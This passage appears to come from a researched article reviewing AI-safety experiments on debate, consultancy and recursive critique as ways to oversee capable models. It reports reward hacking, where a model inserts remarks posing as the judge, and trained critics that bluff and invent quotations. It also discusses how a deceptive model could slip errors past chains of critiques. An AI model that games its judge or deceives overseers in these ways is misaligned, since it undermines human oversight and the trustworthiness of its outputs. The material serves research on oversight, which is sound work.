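| 75% sure | Quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either payment scheme. If anything, judges with a weak incentive to abstain did slightly worse with the arguments than without them.

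Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers rated all the arguments about four of the stories on a ten-point scale, where ten meant they couldn't think of a better argument. Arguments for right and wrong answers both averaged above seven. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But the writers never had to defend their arguments, and the judges couldn't ask them questions. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for this kind of question, though it might still help with highly technical ones.

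### Hiding the story from the judge

For the 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Judges now saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. They could also question the debaters and decide when the debate ended, so a debater who lied always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose the lie.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because the first debate would have revealed too much of the plot.

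The researchers chose questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two of context could settle. Judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer before the debate, and in 91% of debates they started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, which the software highlighted to show the judge that they appeared word for word in the story. Debaters could still invent an interpretation or leave out an inconvenient scene.

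After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see, and either asked for another round or stopped. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. The best possible score is zero. Suppose a judge asks for two more rounds and ends up 80% sure of an answer. If the judge reports 80%, the score will be −0.42 if the answer is right and −2.42 if it is wrong, which averages out at −0.82. If the judge claims to be 99% sure, the two scores are −0.11 and −6.74, and the average falls to −1.44.

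Judges therefore do best if they report how sure they really are. The small penalty for each round gives them a reason to stop when they don't expect to learn much more. Without it, they could keep going until the debaters had quoted most of the story. However, the scores only determined places on a leaderboard, and participants earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores.

### Consultancy as a worst case

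Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In consultancy, the judge sees both possible answers and questions a single consultant, who argues for one of them, chosen at random. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge can receive the same amount of material in both formats.

Consultancy is meant to represent a bad outcome of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's ratings. Like the physicist paid for convincing answers, a model trained this way may learn only to sound truthful. A dishonest consultant behaves like a model that has fully learned to do this.

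In both formats, the researchers used a question about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats or wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest debater argued for the second answer, quoting Pashkov's remark that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States". After the opening statements, the judge gave that answer a probability of 70%.

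The honest debater kept returning to a later part of the story, in which the arrested Cubans claim they were framed, and finally quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge noticed that all this happened after the sale and that the other debater had not disputed it, and ended the debate 99% sure of the right answer. In the consultancy, an expert defended the wrong answer with much the same evidence, and the judge did not find the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the contrast, so it isn't a typical sample.

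### A ten-point difference

The table gives results for human experts and for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the researchers later tried in the same roles. All the judges were human. The intervals are rough estimates based on the number of trials.

| Expert | Format | Trials | Judges correct | Approximate 95% interval | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 79–90% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
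| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 65–83% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 69–87% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71–89% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. The researchers estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debates took 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but debaters wrote more per round, so the reduction in reading was smaller. Multiplying average rounds by average text per round gives about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy.

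The evidence for the difference in accuracy is fairly weak. The researchers report a p-value of 0.04, meaning that if the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy. One more mistake in debate, or one fewer in consultancy, would have raised the p-value above the conventional limit of 0.05. The true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points.

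In the comments on habryka's link post *Debate helps supervise human experts* (2023), a reader argued that such a result was close to a negative one. A co-author of the study replied that this was the comparison where the team had expected a clear difference from the start. He acknowledged that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons and said they would have liked more data, but each human debate took about two hours of people's time.

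The judges' scores are a further reason for caution. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Consultancy judges did worse than this on average, and debate judges did only a little better, averaging −0.89. Debate judges would have averaged about −0.75 if they had reported 84% confidence in their chosen answer every time, but they were too often very sure of a wrong answer. Barnes had wanted to know whether judges could be right with very high reliability. Even when these judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

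Judges also differed in ability. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, while the rest were right in about 80% of theirs. A co-author wrote in the same discussion that he was one of the two and that the other was also on the research team. This suggests that someone who has spent months designing a debate experiment may judge debates better than an ordinary overseer would. The gap with consultancy can't be recalculated as six points by leaving these two out of the debate results, because they also judged in the other formats.

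### Conditions added along the way

The researchers collected human debates from February to August 2023, but didn't develop the consultancy format until June or add GPT-4 until July. By then some participants had left, others had arrived, and those who remained had months of practice. The team therefore didn't assign each question at random to one of the four formats, which would have made a cleaner experiment.

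This could have biased the comparison in either direction. Judges in the later consultancies had more general experience, which should have helped them. But they had practised mainly on debates, and were still learning how to question a consultant when the team began holding regular feedback sessions. They used these sessions to exchange advice, such as asking a consultant to extend a quote or show passages from parts of the story that hadn't come up. Consultants learned too, and one tip for a dishonest consultant was to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

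Michael and colleagues checked whether differences between judges could explain the result. After they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still barely significant (p = 0.0487). The adjustment doesn't account for which experts took part or how much practice the participants had.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

A model trained on human approval normally chooses which answer to give. *Open consultancy*, a forum post, argues that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy, in which an expert chooses a side and is rewarded for convincing the judge. If the truth is usually easier to argue for, even an expert who doesn't care about the truth will usually choose it.

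The post gives an example in which the argument for the right answer is only slightly more convincing on average, and the judge's reaction to any particular argument varies a lot. A judge who compares one argument for each side will do little better than guess. But an expert who can't predict the judge's reaction has the best chance of winning with the right answer and so will always choose it, which means that anyone who accepts the expert's choice will be right every time.

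The figures from the NYU experiment fit this argument. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest ones convinced the judge about 88% of the time. So a consultant who wanted only to win would usually have done better by defending the truth. Lying would still have worked better on questions where the wrong answer was easier to argue for, and the averages don't show how many of those there were.

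A co-author of the study replied that the team fixed the odds at 50% to measure how much the judge learns from each format. If an expert is right 90% of the time, a judge can be 90% accurate by deferring to it without supervising anything. He added that debaters could also choose their answers, so a fair test would compare open consultancy with an equally open form of debate. Another commenter doubted that the truth would have an advantage when the judge knows far less than the expert. A non-expert might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational, and would need to see the two side by side.

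The 50% rule is reasonable for measuring how much the judge gains from hearing an opponent. But under that rule, the ten-point difference compares debate with an expert who lies half the time, not with the way people train models now.

### Does skill help debate and harm consultancy?

Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert. They regarded GPT-4 as a weak debater and the students as strong ones. From GPT-4 to the students, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. They concluded optimistically that, if this pattern continued, debate would become more useful as models improved, while approval from a single judge would become less reliable.

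Neither the rise in debate nor the fall in consultancy was statistically significant. Together they amount to about 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 16, so the numbers alone are not enough to establish the pattern.

A larger problem is that GPT-4 and the students differed in much more than skill. GPT-4 often failed to quote the story. It quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes. It also had only written instructions and two examples to learn from, whereas the students had months of practice and feedback.

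GPT-4 had also been through training meant to make it helpful and honest, which may have made it bad at lying specifically. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. With human consultants, judges were more accurate when the consultant defended the right answer. Judges found that if they asked the model to summarise the whole story, it sometimes gave away the answer it was supposed to be arguing against. A human consultant would be unlikely to make this mistake. The high accuracy in GPT-4 consultancies may therefore come from the model's reluctance or inability to deceive, so it is little evidence of how a less skilled but equally determined liar would do.

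To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would have to compare more and less skilled debaters of the same kind. The human data might have allowed a rough comparison of experienced students with beginners, but nearly all the participants had experience of debate or argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later tested the effect of skill by making model debaters more persuasive.

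### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues also based their optimism on an analysis of the mistakes. They read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often several per case.

In 11 of the 24 failed debates (46%), the honest debater did not make good use of the evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third, the judge ended the debate too soon, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's latest reasoning. The researchers thought better debaters, more careful judges or a rule requiring an extra round could prevent many of these errors.

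The failed consultancies looked harder to fix. In 13 of the 25 (52%), the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which scene to ask about, and a more skilful consultant would be better at hiding it. In a debate, the opponent knows where the scene is and has an incentive to quote it.

The error analysis explains well why an opponent helps, but it is weaker evidence that debate will improve as debaters get better. The researchers looked for opportunities that the honest side missed in the 24 debates it lost. They had no comparable way to look for opportunities that liars missed in the 130 debates the honest side won, because they would have had to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. More skill would help both sides, but the analysis mainly shows how it would help the honest side.

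Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their liars may have overlooked a strategy that reliably beats the judge. The liars may also have given up too easily, a possibility that had worried Irving and Askell. Michael and colleagues think that finding out would take more optimisation pressure, meaning debaters more strongly selected or trained to win, and that this may become practical only with AI debaters.

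### What withholding a story can imitate

The experiment is a form of sandwiching in which the only expertise gap is that the debaters have read a text the judge has not. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research, Michael (2024) describes reading comprehension as a common proxy, chosen because repeatable tests are hard to design. Each new story creates a new gap, even for a judge who has taken part many times. An answer key shows who was right, and certified quotes give the judge some facts to rely on.

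The judge in these debates lacks only information. Once a debater quotes the right passage, the judge can understand it as well as the debater can. The physics debates also required judges to follow unfamiliar concepts. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They point out that their questions, rules and aims were very different from OpenAI's, so the problem may return with harder questions.

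Using stories also favours knowledge that a debater can point to in a text. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story before the judge decided. An expert whose judgment comes from thousands of past cases may have no short passage to quote. Michael and colleagues mention intuition and practical know-how as kinds of knowledge that debate might fail to extract.

Judges also had no stake in the answers and no firm opinions beforehand on questions such as why a fictional spy sold guns to the Cubans. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether debate can change the mind of someone who starts with a strong belief or prejudice, which Irving and Askell had hoped to test.

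Even with fiction, what counted as the truth was not always clear. Judges had to identify the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so debaters sometimes had to argue about what the author probably had in mind. In 13% of the failed debates, the question was faulty. Honest debaters also misread stories, and at least one lied deliberately because it seemed likely to help, so the researchers didn't tell judges to rule automatically against anyone caught lying. Judges usually did so anyway when the lie was obvious.

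### Why the 2022 arguments didn't help

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why they found a benefit when the earlier studies had not. Their judges could let a debate run as long as they wanted and could ask questions. They also couldn't read the story, while the judges in 2022 could skim it and may have learned more that way than from the arguments.

All three are plausible, but the 2023 experiment changed them together, so it can't show which one mattered. Pilot debates provide some evidence that questions help. Without them, judges stayed confused about basic points, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The layperson in OpenAI's computer-science debate had similarly misunderstood the question. Skimming probably mattered too, especially in the two-turn study, where judges had up to five minutes with the story.

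The studies also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the story and quotes for both answers, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposing experts were better than one. Debate could beat consultancy even if arguments add nothing to a balanced set of quotes, because a consultant supplies quotes for only one side.

The choice of quotations might explain the 2023 result, but the amount can't, since consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters only 3.5%. In the debate about Pashkov, the decisive step was showing the judge a scene that the dishonest side would never have quoted. Michael and colleagues think the arguments mattered too, because a judge can trust a claim more when a well-informed opponent has failed to refute it.

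An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving another group of judges all the quotes from a debate but nothing the debaters wrote themselves. None of the three studies did this with judges who couldn't see the story. If such judges did almost as well as those who read the full debate, an opponent would help mainly by finding the right passage, and debate would be much less useful on questions where there is nothing to quote.

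## Critiques of critiques, tested on people and on models

A debate judge relies on an opponent to expose a bad argument. Recursive critique gives that job to a chain of reviewers. One reviewer assesses an answer, another assesses the review, and the overseer only has to judge the final review.

The first step, critiquing an answer, already works with real models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that human evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read critiques written by a model. However, the critiques also need to be checked.

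Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest that checking gets easier at each level of critique. They start from the common view that verifying something is easier than producing it. A critique is also something produced, so judging a critique should be easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique should be easier still. For example, a critique of a long proof has already picked out the steps that matter, so the next reader can concentrate on those.

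They tested this first with people criticising people, then with people criticising models, and finally with models criticising models. Few other researchers have run a single protocol with human stand-ins first and models afterwards, although the New York University team added GPT-4 to its debates partway through.

### One question, level by level

At the bottom of the chain, two people each answer a question Q and explain their reasoning. These are the responses, R₁ and R₂. A critic reads both and writes a critique, which includes the critic's own answer. The next person reads the question, both responses and two such critiques, and writes a second-order critique. In general,

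Cⁿ(Q, R₁, R₂, …, C₁ⁿ⁻¹, C₂ⁿ⁻¹) → (Tⁿ, Aⁿ),

where Cⁿ is a critique at level n, Tⁿ is its reasoning and Aⁿ is its answer to the original question. The answer makes scoring simple, because the researchers can compare it with an answer key at every level.

The instructions for participants include an example about a Chinese text on traditional crafts. The question asks which of four options does not show the value of passing these crafts on:

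- A: using ploughs, harrows and hoes in farming
- B: making medical pottery and bamboo utensils
- C: papermaking, printing and dyeing
- D: paper-cutting, shadow puppets and New Year paintings

The first response chooses A, on the grounds that this option is about using tools, not making them. The second chooses B because the text mentions pottery for the kitchen but not for medicine.

Both critics favor the second response. One points out that a line the first response quotes, about farm tools bearing the marks of handicraft, is evidence against that response's answer. The other makes a similar point and confirms that option B contradicts the text about the pottery.

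The second-order critic also answers B, but objects that the second critic's case against A is weak because "handicraft" and "traditional craft" may not mean the same thing. The pottery still supports B.

The instructions also give an example of a bad second-order critique, which says only that both critics are right and the answer is B. It would score as well as the careful example because the researchers measured whether the final answer was correct, not how well the critic had judged the critiques.

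### People judging people

The participants were 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked as full-time data annotators. They worked on 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five tests: English reading (CET-6, a test for Chinese university students), Chinese reading and mathematics from the national college entrance examination, and two kinds of question from the civil service examination. Wen and colleagues assigned people to levels at random, so the same people wrote responses, critiques and second-order critiques.

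The person making the final judgment benefits from everyone else's work, so a fair comparison must give the lower levels the same amount of effort. A second-order critique takes five pieces of work: two responses, two critiques and the final judgment. With the same effort, the researchers could hold a vote among five responses, or collect two responses and hold a vote among three critiques. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

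| Test | Response | Critique | Second-order critique | Vote of five responses | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Other civil service questions | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

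Accuracy rose with each level of critique on every test, but most of the advantage disappeared when the methods were compared at equal effort. Second-order critiques beat a vote of three critiques by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. The two methods tied on the Chinese reading test.

The researchers tried a third level on two of the tests, and it raised accuracy to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics. This was about two questions better than the best vote for the same effort.

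The second baseline, naive voting, takes the most common answer among everything the critic has read and breaks ties at random. It is a very weak baseline for first-order critics, who have read only two responses, because a vote between two answers is on average as accurate as a single response. Second-order critics had four answers to count and still beat the naive vote by 3 to 9 points, so they were doing more than counting, though they may have been solving the question themselves.

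Participants also became more confident at each level. In mathematics, their average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.2 for responses to 4.0 for second-order critiques. They usually worked faster too. In Chinese reading, a response took 17.8 minutes and a second-order critique 10.3, although in mathematics the time rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.5 minutes. These times cover one person's work, while the whole Chinese chain, including two responses and two critiques, took about 74 minutes of labour. The total would matter less in the intended system, where an AI would do everything below the top level.

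### Better inputs or an easier task?

Rising accuracy does not by itself show that judging gets easier, because the material being judged also gets better. In mathematics, a first-order critic read responses that were right 66% of the time, while a second-order critic read critiques that were right 83% of the time.

Suppose a judge accepts any answer both inputs agree on, and picks the right side 80% of the time when only one input is right. If the inputs start out 66% accurate and their errors are independent, the judge's accuracy at the next three levels is 79%, 89% and 95%. The participants' actual accuracy in mathematics was 83%, 91% and 94%. The hypothetical judge's accuracy rises in nearly the same way, even though the task never gets easier.

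This calculation shows that the main figures from Wen and colleagues are consistent with both explanations. It doesn't show that Wen and colleagues are wrong, because it assumes independent errors, and real errors aren't independent, especially when two critics have read the same responses. The shorter times are better evidence that the task is easier, but people may also finish sooner because they see two critics agree and stop looking.

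A more direct test would use only the questions on which the two critiques disagreed, and measure whether people settled these disagreements more reliably at higher levels. The researchers published this breakdown for models but not for people.

### People judging models

In the second stage, the same annotators oversaw responses and critiques written by two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version had 7 billion parameters and the other 72 billion. The tests were harder than before and used the last two multiple-choice questions from college entrance papers in mathematics, and reading questions from an examination for students majoring in English.

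The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The difference between a human figure and the model's figure one column to its left is what the overseer added, because the model's figure is the accuracy of the material the person had just read.

| Test and model | Who | Response | Critique | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | People | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
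| Mathematics, 7B | Model | 46.1 | 47.7 | 50.8 | – |
| Mathematics, 72B | People | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics, 72B | Model | 63.3 | 61.7 | 64.1 | – |
| English, 7B | People | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 7B | Model | 52.3 | 61.7 | 64.8 | – |

The pattern found with humans partly held with the model. People who read two of the model's responses did better than those responses, and people who read its critiques did better than the critiques. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that recursive critique lets people supervise a model that outperforms them.

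However, much of the improvement could have come from copying. With the larger model in mathematics, people went from 43.8% on their own to 68.8% as critics. They would have reached 63.3% if they had picked one of the model's responses at random each time. So they could have gained about 20 of the 25 points just by trusting the model, and the critic's own judgment accounts for roughly five.

In all three combinations in the table, people were less accurate with a third-order critique than with a second-order one, whereas accuracy had kept rising when people judged people. The drops are only one to three questions, so any one of them could be chance, but they don't support the claim that the process can continue indefinitely. In English with the smaller model, confidence was highest at the third level even though accuracy had fallen, so an overseer who relied on confidence to decide when to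 stop would have stopped at the wrong level.

This stage also lacks the voting baselines used in the first. A vote among several of the model's responses might have done as well as a person at the top of the chain, and would have been much cheaper.

### Models judging models

Wen and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment with models in every role. In the main kind, one model answered mathematics problems and criticised its own work up to some level, and another gave the final verdict. The researchers used these verdicts to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and had it choose among several answers to each new problem. They measured how close it came to choosing perfectly. If at least one available answer is right for 80% of problems and the reward model picks a right one for 60%, it scores 0.75.

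Higher-order critiques generally gave better results than direct ones when the final critic had 7 billion parameters and supervised a larger model. A critic stronger than the model it supervised did better by looking at the answers directly, perhaps because a weak model's critiques of itself are misleading. The first result is encouraging because people will be weaker than the very capable AI they supervise.

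But people could reject both responses and give another answer, while the models in this experiment had to pick the better of the two. The questions also differed, so the comparison between people and models is less direct than it first appears.

A supplementary experiment was closer to the human version, with models giving their own answer at each level. It used five sets of questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and reading. Across the models tested, critiques at every level showed little improvement over the original responses. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters did somewhat better than most. On mathematics problems that it didn't already answer reliably, its accuracy rose from 31.7% for responses to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the next three levels. People's accuracy had risen from 66% to 94% over the same three steps, though their problems were easier.

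The researchers then separated the results by whether the two inputs were right. For both this Qwen model and Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, the table shows the percentage of cases in which the judge's answer was correct.

| Judge | Inputs | Critique | Second-order | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | One right, one wrong | 55.5 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Both right | 98.4 | 97.1 | 98.9 |
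| Qwen2.5 14B | Both wrong | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | One right, one wrong | 42.3 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Both right | 64.3 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Both wrong | 13.6 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

When exactly one input was right, Qwen did little better than chance and didn't improve at higher levels. Gemma improved, but only to about 51%. Questions that still divide the critics after two rounds are probably the hardest, so accuracy might stay flat even if the task gets somewhat easier at higher levels. Even so, these models mostly repeated what their inputs agreed on.

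To reach 82.5% as first-level critics in mathematics, people must have been much better than this at choosing between conflicting responses. They chose correctly about 86% of the time, assuming that the responses' errors were independent and that critics never answered correctly when both responses were wrong. The results with people alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how these models judge. The models are all small and old by 2026 standards, and a current one might well match the annotators, but someone would have to rerun the test to find out.

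### Abler critics and dishonest ones

In the first stage, critics and overseers came from the same group of 32 people, so there was no expertise gap. When a critic misread a passage, the next reader could recognise the mistake. We can therefore learn very little from this stage about critics far more capable than their overseers, because such critics may make mistakes in steps their overseers can't follow. A critique is also supposed to make checking easier by pointing to the important step, which works only if somebody can find that step. In an obfuscated argument nobody can, so a second critic would have no more to add than the first.

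The second stage did include a gap, though in mathematics the smaller model beat unaided people by only two points. In English, moving from the smaller to the larger model widened the lead over unaided people from 18 points to 31, while human critics' improvement on the responses they had read shrank from 7 points to 1.6, or one question in 64. In mathematics that improvement shrank less, from 7 points to 5.5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the English result is what one would expect if overseers defer more as the model pulls ahead, so that their accuracy keeps rising with the model's while they contribute less. The most important measure to track is how often people correct a wrong critique, particularly when both critiques make the same mistake.

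The three stages also gave no annotator or model an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues asked annotators for clear and well-supported reasoning, and asked the models for their best judgment. No one had to defend an assigned answer, as a dishonest debater does, and no model had been trained to get a false answer past the critics. Every wrong response was an honest mistake, and two people who make honest mistakes often make different ones, so the next reader can notice the difference.

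A deceptive model could remove that clue to get a false answer accepted. In self-critiquing, the same model writes the responses and every critique below the overseer, so it could repeat one error at each level. Wen and colleagues warn that the method might create false confidence in oversight, and that people might design examples to get past the chain of critiques. The closest case in their data is when both inputs are wrong, where the Qwen judge found the right answer less than 2% of the time.

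## What happened when models replaced the people

The New York University team predicted that debate would become more useful as debaters grew more skilled, while a single expert's advice would become less reliable. Its own comparison of students with GPT-4 was too rough to confirm or refute this. Models soon became much better debaters, and researchers began to repeat the experiments without human stand-ins. Some also replaced the human judge with a model, because training through debate takes far more verdicts than people can give.

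### GPT-4-Turbo in the students' place

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran the first strong test, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They followed the New York University design, in which the questions came from QuALITY, the judge could not see the story, and quotes from it were certified. Two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds, each writing without seeing the other's argument for that round. A debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words in either format.

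For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. After a training phase, the researchers chose 21 of 30 annotators as the human judges, based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, so that the selection didn't depend on the answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

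| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

When models debated before human judges, debate beat consultancy by ten points, the same gap as with student debaters. A newer model, tuned instructions and a choice of 16 drafts were enough to produce this gap, which GPT-4 had not done in 2023. The judges also had a better sense of their own reliability. They tended to be underconfident after a debate, whereas the New York University judges were too often very sure of a wrong answer.

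With model judges, debate beat consultancy by 22 points, mainly because the models did so badly with a lone consultant. An experimenter who had used only model judges would have correctly concluded that debate helps, but would have overestimated its benefit to people by a factor of two.

### Does persuasion favour the truth?

Khan and colleagues also tested the prediction about skill, more cleanly than anyone had with people. They measured persuasiveness without using the correct answers. After two debaters had each argued both sides, the one whose answer judges chose more than half the time counted as more persuasive. The researchers ran a tournament among many versions of four models and rated each version on the Elo scale used in chess.

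Each version also got separate ratings for arguing the correct answer, E_C, and the incorrect one, E_I. When two copies of it debate each other, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400)).

The judge is right half the time if the two ratings are equal, and 76% of the time if the version arguing for the correct answer is rated 200 points higher. So the important question is how the rating gap changes as the debater becomes more persuasive overall.

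The researchers made debaters and consultants more persuasive by choosing among more drafts, or by having another model criticise a draft before it was rewritten. This increased the difference between debate and consultancy. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending the right answer than the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. Selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Both results held for model judges that had played no part in choosing the drafts.

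The New York University team had suspected this but couldn't establish it. Here the same model could be more or less persuasive depending on how many drafts it wrote. But in this task the honest debater nearly always has a passage to quote, which may be why extra skill helps that side more. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is also a mild way to push a model toward persuasiveness. It can only find arguments the model would occasionally have written anyway, and a lie that works on almost every judge might not be among them.

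### Out-persuading the champions

Experimenters who recruited skilled debaters hoped the debaters would be nearly as strong as any opponent a judge might face. That hope was still reasonable in 2024, because a good open model only roughly matched experienced human debaters. But in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions.

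If a judge falls for a champion's lie, a current model could presumably produce a lie at least as good. If the judge resists the champion, we can conclude much less than we could in 2023, because the champion is no longer near the top of the range of debating skill. Irving and Askell had expected to believe failures more readily than successes, and this result gives them another reason to do so.

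It doesn't show that the honest side would lose a debate, because that side would have the same skill. Khan and colleagues found that making both sides more persuasive made the truth more likely to win. The students' results are therefore equally poor estimates of how well a modern liar would do and how well a modern opponent would expose the lie.

### Training a model to win

Training puts far more optimization pressure on a model than choosing among its drafts does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* presented the first evidence that training debaters helps judges, after an earlier attempt produced no significant gain. The researchers expected better debaters to lead to better verdicts as long as the debaters' ability to refute arguments improved as fast as their ability to make them. The debaters still defended assigned answers to reading-comprehension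 questions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. One training example worked like this:

1. A generator reasons in private, then writes out a solution.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
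3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. If six verdicts out of eight favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. The shared model learns from both rewards, while the judge stays as it was.

The baseline had no critic, and the judge saw only the solution. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to look for reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's errors instead of getting better at the task.

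The baseline model's answers quickly got worse while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic present, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

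### Critics who learn to bluff

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also cut off critics who had a subtle error to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless something restrains them.

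Even under the limit, the critic behaved worse as training went on. In one version it was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, and instead complained, for example, that a problem hadn't specified whether its numbers were real or complex. Near the peak the generator was right about three times in four, so the critic was usually the dishonest debater, arguing against a correct answer.

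When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic turned to "audacious bluffs" that often misled the judge. It invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading problems. Letting the generator reply helped the weakened judge considerably but did not help the ordinary judge.

Lying didn't help the generator win. In another test, the researchers instructed it to give wrong answers, and it learned during training to ignore the instruction. They suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. Irving and Askell had asked whether the winning strategy is honest. Here the answer depended on the role, because the generator won mostly by being right and the critic won partly by bluffing.

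In a further test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. Barnes and Christiano had seen the same gap between recognizing the right answer and convincing a judge of it among human experts in OpenAI's physics debates. The cause may be more ordinary here, since the judge was noisy and hard to persuade.

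In concurrent experiments that Kenton and colleagues discuss, another team trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solutions also improved, but as training went on, the critic increasingly exploited the judge by winning with spurious objections. Those problems were easier, and the model had nearly mastered them before training began, so the team restricted its private reasoning. Nobody has isolated which of these differences explains why one result was encouraging and the other discouraging.

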